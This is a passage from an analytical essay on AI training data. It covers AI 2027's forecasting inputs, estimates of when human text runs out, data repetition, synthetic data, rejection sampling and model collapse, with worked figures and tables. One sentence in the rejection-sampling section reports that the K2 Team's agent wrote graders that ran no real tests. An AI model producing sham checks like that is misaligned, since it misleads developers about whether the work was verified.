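Trends matter most for the years up to 2026. AI Futures Project published five research supplements with the scenario, on compute, timelines, the speed of progress after automated coding, the goals of AIs, and security, but none on training data. Lifland told Filan that the team did much of the compute forecast early and copied the results into the story, while the later work on timelines mainly explained existing reasoning.

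Extending a trend also requires judgement. The timelines work used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person. In the original timelines model, Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth in this length, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. Two versions of the model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that codes better than people. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for the possibility that the model was wrong.

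The team collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical work. The reviewers named by AI Futures Project include Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims that AGI is near, so being listed does not imply agreement. The team also offered at least $250 to anyone who changed their mind on an important forecast. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue.

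The war games are tabletop exercises in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the development of AGI. About 25 of these exercises informed the scenario. Participants have included researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. An exercise can show how rivals might respond to one another in ways a single author would miss. But play begins in the scenario's April 2027, after the company has built a superhuman coder. AI Futures Project chose that date as the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The players therefore do not test the training methods that the scenario describes for January and March.

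Experience inside a company could help more here, since companies keep their training methods secret. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, but the list of inputs doesn't show which predictions rely on what he learned there. The field changes so fast that this knowledge would have been out of date by 2025. He wrote that an earlier change in his timelines came mostly from public information, not from what he had seen at OpenAI.

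Forecasting tournaments and surveys can collect many people's probabilities, but their questions need outcomes that somebody can check, such as benchmark scores. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, had a question about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which 0 is the starting solution and 1 is a strong reference solution. CFG reports that the best score in 2024 was 0.75 and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.21. A model could reach 1.21 after training on recordings, on RL environments or on neither, so even a perfect forecast of the score would not show what the model was trained on. Checking a forecast of what models are trained on would require figures that companies rarely publish.

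### A more formal procedure

The Centre for Future Generations used a more systematic method for its five scenarios. Between August 2024 and April 2025, CFG worked through these steps:

1. The team listed 25 factors that could affect important decisions about AI, and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible.
2. It treated each of the nine as true or false. One was whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times faster. Nine such factors give 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds.
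3. It looked at the factors in pairs and threes, and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy.
4. It grouped the remaining worlds into about ten stories and drafted each one year by year.
5. It revised them with comments from 20 outside experts, and later combined and changed some of the stories.

This makes it harder to overlook a possibility just because it doesn't follow from the story so far, but the team still had to judge what was plausible or relevant. For example, CFG left out worlds with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. It said it did this because misuse matters more for policy, not because those worlds were unlikely. The number of scenarios with a certain feature therefore doesn't show how probable that feature is, and CFG deliberately gave no likelihoods. The result also isn't fully independent of *AI 2027*, because CFG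 drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 story and included both him and Lifland among its experts.

*AI 2027* took many of its compute figures from a separate forecast, while CFG wrote its stories first and then estimated the growth in compute that would fit each one.

None of CFG's nine core factors is about training data, but one of the original 25 was. That factor, "data wall breached", would be true if developers increased the supply of useful, high-quality text at least fivefold through methods such as synthetic data or self-play. CFG dropped it from the core list because it saw the data wall mainly as a cause of the automation of AI research, which was already on the list. The definition is nearly precise enough for a forecasting question, but it still needs a starting quantity and an agreed way to decide which text is useful.

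## The argument that human text runs out

To predict when AI developers will run out of text, a forecaster has to know how much useful text exists and how fast training sets are growing. Epoch AI estimated both in 2022 and again in 2024. The argument goes like this:

1. The public text that people have written is finite, and the amount grows slowly.
2. Training sets grow much faster.
3. As companies put more compute into pretraining, they need more text to keep getting good results from it.
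4. So at some point pretraining has to stop growing, or developers have to find other data or manage with less text.

The link between compute and text comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to many small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, write as

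L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the cost of having too small a model, and the term with D is the cost of having too little text. If D stays fixed, a bigger model reduces only the term with N.

A model that uses all its weights for every token makes the best use of training compute at about 20 training tokens per weight. Compute (C) is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The best D is therefore about √(20C/6), so a company with four times the compute wants twice as much text.

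A company could also keep the same text and enlarge only the model. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that this could improve models as much as up to 100 times more compute would, before the gains level off. Running out of text would therefore slow progress in pretraining gradually, over several years.

### How much text there is

Epoch published its first projection in *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022). The team assumed that high-quality text was split roughly evenly between scraped web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, and estimated the total at about 10 trillion tokens. It expected developers to use all the high-quality text by about 2024, with a 90% interval from 2023 to 2025. It projected that low-quality text would last until 2032 if training sets kept growing at their past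 rate, or until 2040 if their growth depended on projected compute.

The team called its assumptions unrealistic because they left out synthetic data and better methods. It estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

In the 2024 revision of the full paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, in *Will we run out of data?* (first posted in 2022), built the estimate up from measurements:

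1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, this gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
3. Between 10% and 40% of this text, after removal of duplicates, is good enough to train on.
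4. Developers can use the same text several times, which multiplies its value by three to five.

Middle values for the last two steps give 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4, or about 400 trillion tokens. The published summary by Villalobos and colleagues gives around 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This is an "effective" stock, so if a model is trained on the same text four times, that text counts as nearly four times as many tokens.

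The new median date for using it all was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Two findings by other researchers explain the four-year change. Carefully filtered web text trained models better than curated collections did, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Repeating text did little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Similar findings about which text is useful, or how often it can be repeated, could move the date again.

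### Working out the date

Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had grown about 2.4 times a year between 2010 and 2024, and that the largest were around 10 trillion tokens. They put the growth of the indexed web at 0% to 10% a year. If the effective stock was 300 trillion tokens at the start of 2024 and grows 5% a year, the two are equal after t years, where

10 × 2.4ᵗ = 300 × 1.05ᵗ

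so t = ln 30 / ln(2.4/1.05), or about 4.1 years. That is early 2028, the same year as Epoch's median. Other assumptions give other dates:

| Effective stock at start of 2024 | Growth of training sets | Date of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2.4 times a year | Late 2026 |
| 300 trillion | 2.4 times a year | Early 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2.4 times a year | Mid-2029 |
| 300 trillion | 1.5 times a year | Mid-2033 |

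A tenfold difference in the stock of human text moves the date it runs out by less than three years, because training sets grow so fast. The growth rate matters more, and companies choose it.

One such choice is overtraining, which means training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla balance recommends. Companies do this because small models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the text would last until 2027 if companies used 5 times the recommended tokens per weight, and until 2025 if they used 100 times. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 10 times the recommended number.

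In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, updated the growth rate to 2.7 times a year. It kept the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock and still projected that training runs could use all of it before 2030. It added that images and video might fill the gap if synthetic data did not.

### Reading the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how quickly further passes through a dataset, or epochs, lose value. They trained one model with 8.7 billion weights on a single pass through 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size on four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

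They fitted this formula to the results:

D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have worked equally well. For a collection of 1 trillion tokens, it gives:

| Passes | Tokens read | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 trillion | 1.97 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
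| 8 | 8 trillion | 6.6 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion |

The value can never exceed 16 trillion, however often the model reads the text. The formula also doesn't account for repetition making a model worse, which Muennighoff and colleagues saw in some runs with many passes.

Lovelace and colleagues corrected this by adding a penalty to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, so repetition does more harm when the model is large or the text is scarce. They then tested the model size and number of passes that each law predicted would work best. With 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla law's prediction was 700 million weights and 10 passes, while a fuller version of their own law gave 2.2 billion weights and 3 passes. The larger model did better, with a perplexity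 (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token) of 17.7 against 20.4. The team also found that strong weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, cut the penalty by about 70%.

In autumn 2026, Chai and Xiong's *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* compared each repeated run directly with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes with up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten passes with 300. At half value, five passes over a text are worth about as much as one pass over three times as much fresh text, which is at the bottom of the range Epoch used.

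Chai and Xiong also found that the best number of passes over a fixed collection of text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew along with the model, the best number barely changed. A company that has used up the web would be in the less favourable position of training larger models on a fixed collection.

It is uncertain how far this would limit it, because even the 2-billion-weight model is tiny by frontier standards. The order of the text also matters. Chai and Xiong got much worse results when they repeated each part of the collection several times before moving on to the next, even with the same number of repetitions.

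Repetition may work better in later stages of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when models are trained to imitate long worked solutions, several passes over a smaller set can beat one pass over a larger set at equal compute.

Developers can also spend extra compute to learn more from the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repetition, a stronger penalty on large weights, larger models and ensembles (separately trained models whose predictions are averaged). With 200 million tokens, the combination could in principle match the loss that the baseline recipe would reach with about five times as much data. The researchers predict that the saving will persist with more data, but a frontier training set is about 100,000 times larger.

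### Other sources

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and its videos to 1,350 trillion, and concluded that this was not enough to prevent a bottleneck. A year later, Epoch AI thought that images, video and audio might increase the stock of data tenfold or more. If training datasets grow 2.7 times a year, a tenfold increase in the stock would delay the bottleneck by a little over two years.

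Both estimates depend on the number of tokens assigned to images and video. The 2024 work used about 30 tokens for each image or second of video, but a model doesn't necessarily learn as much from a second of video as from 30 tokens of text. Epoch noted in its update that models still did worse on visual questions than on harder text questions.

Private text is also plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that using them would delay the bottleneck by about a year and a half. They doubted this would happen because it would seriously violate users' privacy, the text is probably worse than ordinary web pages, and competing companies control different parts of it.

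Companies couldn't pay people to write enough new text, either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The $4 billion a year that OpenBrain spends on recordings in *AI 2027* would buy only a small fraction of that. Recordings therefore can't match the volume of web text, so they would have to be far more useful per token to replace it.

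Better filtering raised Epoch's estimate in 2024, but stricter filters also leave less text to train on. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly with noisy collections. Adding code helped more, roughly doubling the effective amount of data even when they tested the models only on ordinary language.

### How large the shortfall could become

The Chinchilla balance of 20 tokens per weight doesn't suit the many current models that are sparse, meaning they use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights and was trained on about 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 670 per active weight. Part of the excess may be deliberate overtraining, but sparse models do seem to need a higher ratio. Any estimate of the shortfall depends heavily on the ratio assumed.

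Suppose the largest pretraining run uses 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and that compute grows four to five times a year until 2028, the rate Epoch AI reports since 2010, and tenfold over the following three years. Suppose also that a company can collect 200 trillion different tokens. This is about 40% of the indexed web, or less text supplemented with images and video. The desired number of tokens is √(rC/6), where r is the number of tokens per active weight:

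| Year | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted at r = 20 | Tokens wanted at r = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 200 trillion |
| 2027 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 130 trillion | 450 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 260 trillion | 890 trillion |
| 2031 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 820 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

At the higher ratio, the company has just enough data in 2026, less than a quarter of what it wants in 2028, and about a fourteenth in 2031. At the lower ratio, it has enough until 2028 and about a quarter of what it wants in 2031.

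The company could work around a shortage of this size by training on its data more times and making the model larger than it would with unlimited text. If it divides a 14-fold shortfall equally between the two, it trains on the data 3.8 times and makes the model 3.8 times larger. Chai and Xiong found that a roughly equal split of extra compute worked best until the repetitions had lost about half their value. At the resulting 17 tokens per weight, that would happen after about five passes. By that standard even the 2031 run would still benefit from repeating its data, but the calculation extends results from models with a few hundred million weights to one with tens of trillions.

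### Whether developers have reached the limit

No published training set is close to Epoch's 300 trillion tokens. The largest figure here, for a small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, comes from *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while DeepSeek says only that it used more than 32 trillion tokens. The other new figures come from the developers' reports, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

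| Model | Tokens read in pretraining |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 family (2025) | 36 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion |
| Beam (2026) | 23.8 trillion |
| K2-Horizon, largest model (2026) | 15.1 trillion |
| Motif 3 (2026) | 12.5 trillion |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 8.2 trillion |

These counts are only roughly comparable. Motif's tokenizer fits more text into each token, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with the other tokenizers its developers tried. Several of the sets also include synthetic text, so their totals are higher than the amount of human text used.

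If training datasets grew 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Qwen3 was ahead of that trend, but the 2026 models are well behind it. The leading American companies don't publish their totals, but they have more compute and could be closer to the trend.

The date Epoch projected in 2022 passed without an obvious halt. Llama 3 had already used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than that projection's estimate of the stock of high-quality text. Epoch's 2024 projection is harder to judge because its 80% interval runs until 2032. Its fastest version, in which 100-fold overtraining uses up the text by 2025, doesn't match any published training set.

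There are signs of a shortage in particular kinds of text. Beam's developers had 13.7 trillion unique tokens, and they trained on the code an average of 2.3 times and on the scientific and technical material 2.1 times. Yet they used only about 70% as many tokens of multilingual web text as they had available. They were short of the kinds of text they wanted most. Developers can therefore run out of new code or scientific text long before they exhaust the whole web, which a single exhaustion date doesn't show.

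Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two other explanations for a pause in the growth of pretraining runs: a shortage of chips and cheaper ways of improving models. An Epoch researcher quoted there estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had at the time.

Reasoning training, one of the cheaper methods, also needs much less human text. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers to generate trillions of tokens for RL. A company might therefore adopt the ingredients in *AI 2027* because they improve its models more cheaply, even if it has plenty of web text left. Heavy spending on them would support the forecast of what models will be trained on, but would not show that human text had run out.

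## Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or substantially rewritten. A company that is short of human text can use it as an additional source. The term covers paraphrased blog posts, invented textbook chapters, and mathematics solutions that have passed a check. These work quite differently in training, so a result about one may not hold for the others.

### How developers make it

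In rephrasing, a model rewrites a document written by a person. It might turn a web page about tides into a list of questions and answers or an encyclopedia-style article. The facts come from the page, so the model needs little knowledge of tides, though it can copy the page's mistakes and add its own.

A model can also write training text from scratch, given only a topic or an outline. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) made synthetic textbooks by taking keywords from web pages and asking a model with 7 billion weights to write chapters with definitions, examples and exercises. The generator then supplies the facts as well as the words. Microsoft pioneered this approach with its Phi models, and the developers of Phi-4 acknowledge that models trained this way can have a weaker grasp of facts and be more prone to making things up.

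Synthetic data also includes the checked solutions from rejection sampling and the teacher's outputs in distillation. Distillation overlaps with the other methods, because the teacher can rephrase text, write from scratch or solve problems. Large companies routinely distil their biggest models into smaller, cheaper ones, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly distilled its models.

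The teacher can be the same model with better instructions. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a common technique in which the developer tells a model that it is a helpful, honest chatbot, collects its replies, and then trains the model on those replies with the instructions removed. Afterwards, the model behaves as if the instructions were always there.

Some cases are harder to classify. A web page rewritten by a model is synthetic even if every fact in it came from a person, because a model generated the words that the next model learns to predict. Ten rewrites of a page therefore count as ten pages of synthetic text, though they may contain no new facts. Whether a human answer edited by a model is synthetic depends on how much the model changed. The answer is still human if the model only corrected the spelling, but it is synthetic if the model reorganised the argument and rewrote most of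 the sentences. There is no agreed threshold, so two developers could report different amounts of synthetic text for the same collection.

The attempts a model makes during RL literally fit the definition, since the model writes them and its weights change as a result, but counting them would make all RL a form of synthetic data. It is more useful to count an attempt as RL if the developer uses it only to calculate an update, and as synthetic data once the developer saves it for a model to imitate. The same attempt can therefore count as RL at first and as synthetic data later.

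Researchers also define synthetic data in other ways. Kang and colleagues include text from automated pipelines, so arithmetic exercises that a program fills in with numbers would count. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), a theoretical paper, includes any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, which could include careless work by people.

### Rejection sampling in numbers

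Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time. If it makes 64 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96.

On average, 3.2 of the 64 attempts are correct. A perfect checker keeps only those, so a model that fails 19 times out of 20 can still produce a training set with no wrong solutions.

Now suppose the checker passes every correct solution but also 2% of the wrong ones. About 1.2 of the 60.8 wrong attempts get through, and the share of kept solutions that are correct is 3.2 / (3.2 + 1.2), or about 72%. More than a quarter of the examples are wrong, even though the checker catches 98% of wrong attempts. In general, the correct share is

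p / (p + f(1 − p))

where p is the model's success rate and f is the share of wrong solutions that the checker passes.

| Model's success rate | Correct share if f = 0.1% | If f = 2% | If f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 98% | 83% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 93% | 56% |
| 5% | 98% | 72% | 21% |
| 1% | 91% | 34% | 5% |

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so making 6,400 attempts instead of 64 gives the developer a hundred times as many examples, but the same share of them are wrong. The damage is greatest on hard problems, where new solutions would be most valuable. If the model can't solve a problem at all, there is still a 73% chance that at least one of 64 wrong attempts passes this checker, and then every example the developer keeps for that problem is wrong.

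The 96% figure also holds only if all the problems are equally hard. If the model solves half of them 10% of the time and never solves the rest, its average success rate is still 5%, but 64 attempts per problem will produce a correct solution for only about half of them.

Checkers used in practice can be much weaker than they look. A program that checks only the final answer to a four-option question passes a quarter of random guesses, along with any reasoning the model made up to support them. The K2 Team had a similar problem with code when its agent wrote graders that ran no real tests.

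### When there is no reliable checker

Transformer reports that synthetic data has been fairly effective in mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Business plans, history essays and decisions about which experiment to run are much harder to check. A developer can ask a model to judge the work, but the judge may pass far more than 2% of bad answers. If it passes 20% of them, and the model producing the answers succeeds 5% of the time, only about a fifth of the kept answers are good.

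The judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random either. If it scores confident writing higher, the developer will keep confident wrong answers and train the next model to produce more of them. A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. Two independent judges that each pass 2% of wrong answers would together pass only 0.04%, which raises the correct share in the main example from 72% to 99%. But the second judge adds nothing if both pass the same wrong answers, and two copies of one model may well make the same mistakes.

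Developers can avoid some of this by rephrasing human documents, since a person has already done the thinking, or by paying experts for answers. The company with the best model has no stronger model to copy, so it depends more on human work or on better judges. *AI 2027* forecasts such judges by March 2027.

### Model collapse

The best-known warning about synthetic data is model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. At first the models lose the rare parts of the original data. Later their output bears little resemblance to that data and often has much less variety.

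Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand sentences, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 sentences at random, the chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A new model trained only on those sentences can't learn the fact, and neither can its successors. Each generation loses more. Shumailov and colleagues prove that when each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. A model that is too simple for the data or an imperfect training method can add further errors.

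They tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights. Further training on a collection of Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on similar text from 115 to 34. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation on these continuations. After several rounds without any of the original articles, perplexity had risen by 20 to 28 points. One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers, but by the fifth generation the continuation was about something "translated into more than 100" languages.

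In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. This result got much less attention than the first, although it is closer to what developers do. The experiment also used no filtering. Tests that reject wrong programs, for example, add information from outside the model, which is missing when models only copy each other.

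### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, examined what happens if developers add synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing the original. They trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version, the next model trained only on the new stories, and in another it trained on the original stories and all the synthetic ones so far. The table gives the loss on test stories, where lower is better.

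| Training data | Model with 9 million weights | Model with 126 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories (first generation) | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| Latest synthetic stories only (fourth generation) | 2.39 | 2.23 |
| Original and all synthetic stories (fourth generation) | 1.74 | 1.59 |

The accumulated collection was four times as large, which could have explained the difference. As a check, the smaller model was also trained on an equally large collection of purely synthetic stories, and its loss still rose to 2.18. The results also depended on the "temperature" used to generate the stories. A lower temperature makes a model choose likely words more often. At a lower temperature, the smaller model's loss by the fourth generation was 5.82 if synthetic stories replaced the old ones and 1.75 if they were added to them.

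A simple mathematical model shows why accumulation helps. Here each generation fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, and the first has an average error of 1:

| Training data for each generation | Error after n generations | After 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only, same size | n | 10 |
| Latest synthetic data only, n times as much | Roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n | 2.9 |
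| Original and all synthetic data | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 |

With accumulation, the newest data is only 1/n of the total, so its random noise adds 1/n² to the squared error. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are. The second row grows slowly but without limit. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites an earlier statistical result that, after a single round of replacement, an estimate from synthetic data has twice the variance of one from the real data.

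GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in the language experiment was itself synthetic. The experiment supports keeping the original data, but it can't show what human text in particular contributes. Children's stories also contain few rare facts for a model to lose. In a similar test with pictures of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline, and the models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

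*Strong Model Collapse* appears to contradict this reply, but it makes a different comparison. It finds that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that the effect is worse in larger models if the synthetic data differs significantly from the real data. In one experiment, it holds the total at 500 examples, so each synthetic example replaces a real one, and measures whether the model does worse than with 500 real examples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. Errors can stop growing even if the models remain somewhat worse than they would have been with real data.

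*Position* (2025) argues that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but isn't necessary. If every generation adds the same amount of data, the original data falls to a tenth of the collection after ten generations and eventually to almost nothing, yet the errors can stay bounded. A company that has already used all its good human text can't replace synthetic examples with real ones, so it has to choose between adding synthetic text, repeating the text it has, and training on less.

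### Which mixtures help

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with synthetic textbooks and with text rephrased in a clear encyclopedia style or as questions and answers. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were notably worse. But at larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

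The results for textbooks depended more on the proportions. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds stayed behind. According to Kang and colleagues, the textbook results fit the pattern that theories of model collapse predict, but the results for rephrased text don't. The experiments covered only one generation of training on synthetic data, so they don't show what would happen over many.

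The speed-up of 5 to 10 times probably overstates what a leading company would gain. The web text in the comparison was unfiltered, and rephrasing may help partly by cleaning up messy pages, which companies already do by filtering. The advantage also seemed to depend on scale, as a high synthetic share became slightly less favourable when Kang and colleagues extrapolated to larger models with the same amount of data.

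In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline, a well-filtered web collection called DCLM. They had models turn web pages into mathematics problems, tables, FAQs and tutorials. They then trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM alone gave an average score of 13.8.

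| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| FAQs | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Scores from repeated runs of the same recipe differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so mixing made no clear difference for the mathematics problems but helped the other formats. Most of the older rephrasing methods tested did no better than DCLM. Text in table form raised scores on a reading test by nearly 19 points but lowered them on a test of everyday common sense. Adding web text recovered much of that kind of ability.

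Kang and colleagues found that the best share of synthetic data was about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues found it was 60% to 80%. The results may differ mainly because the two groups measured success differently. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary human text, which favours training on ordinary human text. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of them in question form, and training on pages rephrased as questions and answers gives a model practice at that format. They acknowledge that data can match the benchmarks better without being better data. The 30% figure is approximate because the detailed search by Kang and colleagues tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between, although their main runs included 33%.

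The two groups agree that rephrasing doesn't require the largest generators. Kang and colleagues got better data from a generator with 8 billion weights than from one with 3 billion, but no further gain from one with 70 billion. Niklaus and colleagues found that 1 billion was usually enough, even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, three data centres of Agent-2 copies write training data. That would be wasteful if they were rephrasing web pages, but it could make sense if they were writing solutions to problems that only the best model ever solves.

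A generator that follows its instructions more closely can produce worse training data. Niklaus and colleagues asked two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, for mathematics problems with solutions. All of Qwen 3's sampled outputs had both parts, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's, but models trained on SmolLM2's text did better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with the word "Problem". Niklaus and colleagues call this template collapse and think variety matters more than a consistent format. A strict filter for complete solutions would have favoured Qwen 3's less useful data. Correctness probably matters more in post-training, where a model imitates each solution closely.

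Rephrasing can also make poor web text useful. Models trained only on pages rated low for educational value scored 8.8, and models trained only on highly rated pages scored 11.8. Models trained on a mixture of highly rated pages and rephrased low-rated pages scored 13.0. A developer can therefore recover some value from pages that a filter would discard, which adds to the supply of training text.

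None of this proves that rewriting can replace missing human text, since both groups had plenty of it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tests this directly by limiting the human text. It trains a model with 1.1 billion weights on only 2.2 billion human tokens, a tenth of the ideal amount, and compares rewriting that text with repeating it and with having an unlimited supply of human text. Rewriting a collection once also doesn't enlarge it much. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the average web document had 1,243 tokens and its encyclopedia-style rewrite had 708, so multiplying the text several times requires rewriting each document repeatedly.

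### What developers report using

The most detailed figures for a large model come from Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. Trinity Large is an open-weight model from the American company Arcee AI, with 400 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Another company, DatologyAI, prepared the data and generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens:

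- about 6.5 trillion from web pages
- about 1 trillion in languages other than English
- about 800 billion of code

DatologyAI selected good web documents and had models rewrite them, for example as questions and answers, in a more instructive style, or more densely. It treated selected code files similarly. The full collection held 20 trillion tokens, and Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion of them. If all the synthetic text went into the collection, it made up about 40% of the total, which is between the best shares in the two sets of experiments. The developers credit their data preparation as a whole for the model's results, so the synthetic text's contribution is unclear.

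They describe quality control mostly as choosing the source documents, whereas in rejection sampling the developer tests what the model has written. Choosing sources makes sense for rephrasing, because a good source makes a good rewrite more likely and nobody can run a test on an encyclopedia article.

*Motif 3* gives less detail about amounts but more about timing. General text dominates early pretraining, and the developers then gradually increase the share of science, mathematics, code and synthetic questions and answers. The K2 Team used synthetic text throughout training, from pull requests with invented reasoning in pretraining to the outputs of stronger models in post-training. Other large efforts include Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, for which researchers rephrased 2 trillion tokens, and FinePhrase, an open collection of 486 billion tokens that Niklaus and colleagues built using their own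 findings.

### How far the forecast already holds

Much of what *AI 2027* predicts about synthetic data for January 2027 was already true when the scenario came out in April 2025. R1 and Llama 3.1, which it cites as examples of rejection sampling, were public by then, and Phi-4 had been pretrained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens the year before. The forecasters deserve little credit for predicting that companies would use these methods, but they were right that companies would keep using them.

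The prediction about volume has held up well for open-weight models. Trinity's training data included 8 trillion synthetic tokens, equal to more than half of all the tokens used to train Llama 3 in 2024. Most of that synthetic text was for pretraining, but the passage about Agent-2 concerns post-training. The K2 Team's imitation stage, which used 330 billion tokens, is closer to what that passage describes.

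Developers often evaluate and filter synthetic data, but not always. The K2 Team, for example, used unverified coding trajectories. For rephrased text, filtering often means choosing good sources to rephrase.

Only the claim that a leading company would concentrate on high-quality data "more than ever" was a real forecast in 2025. Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Opus 5 are too brief for outsiders to check it.

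## Recordings of people doing their work

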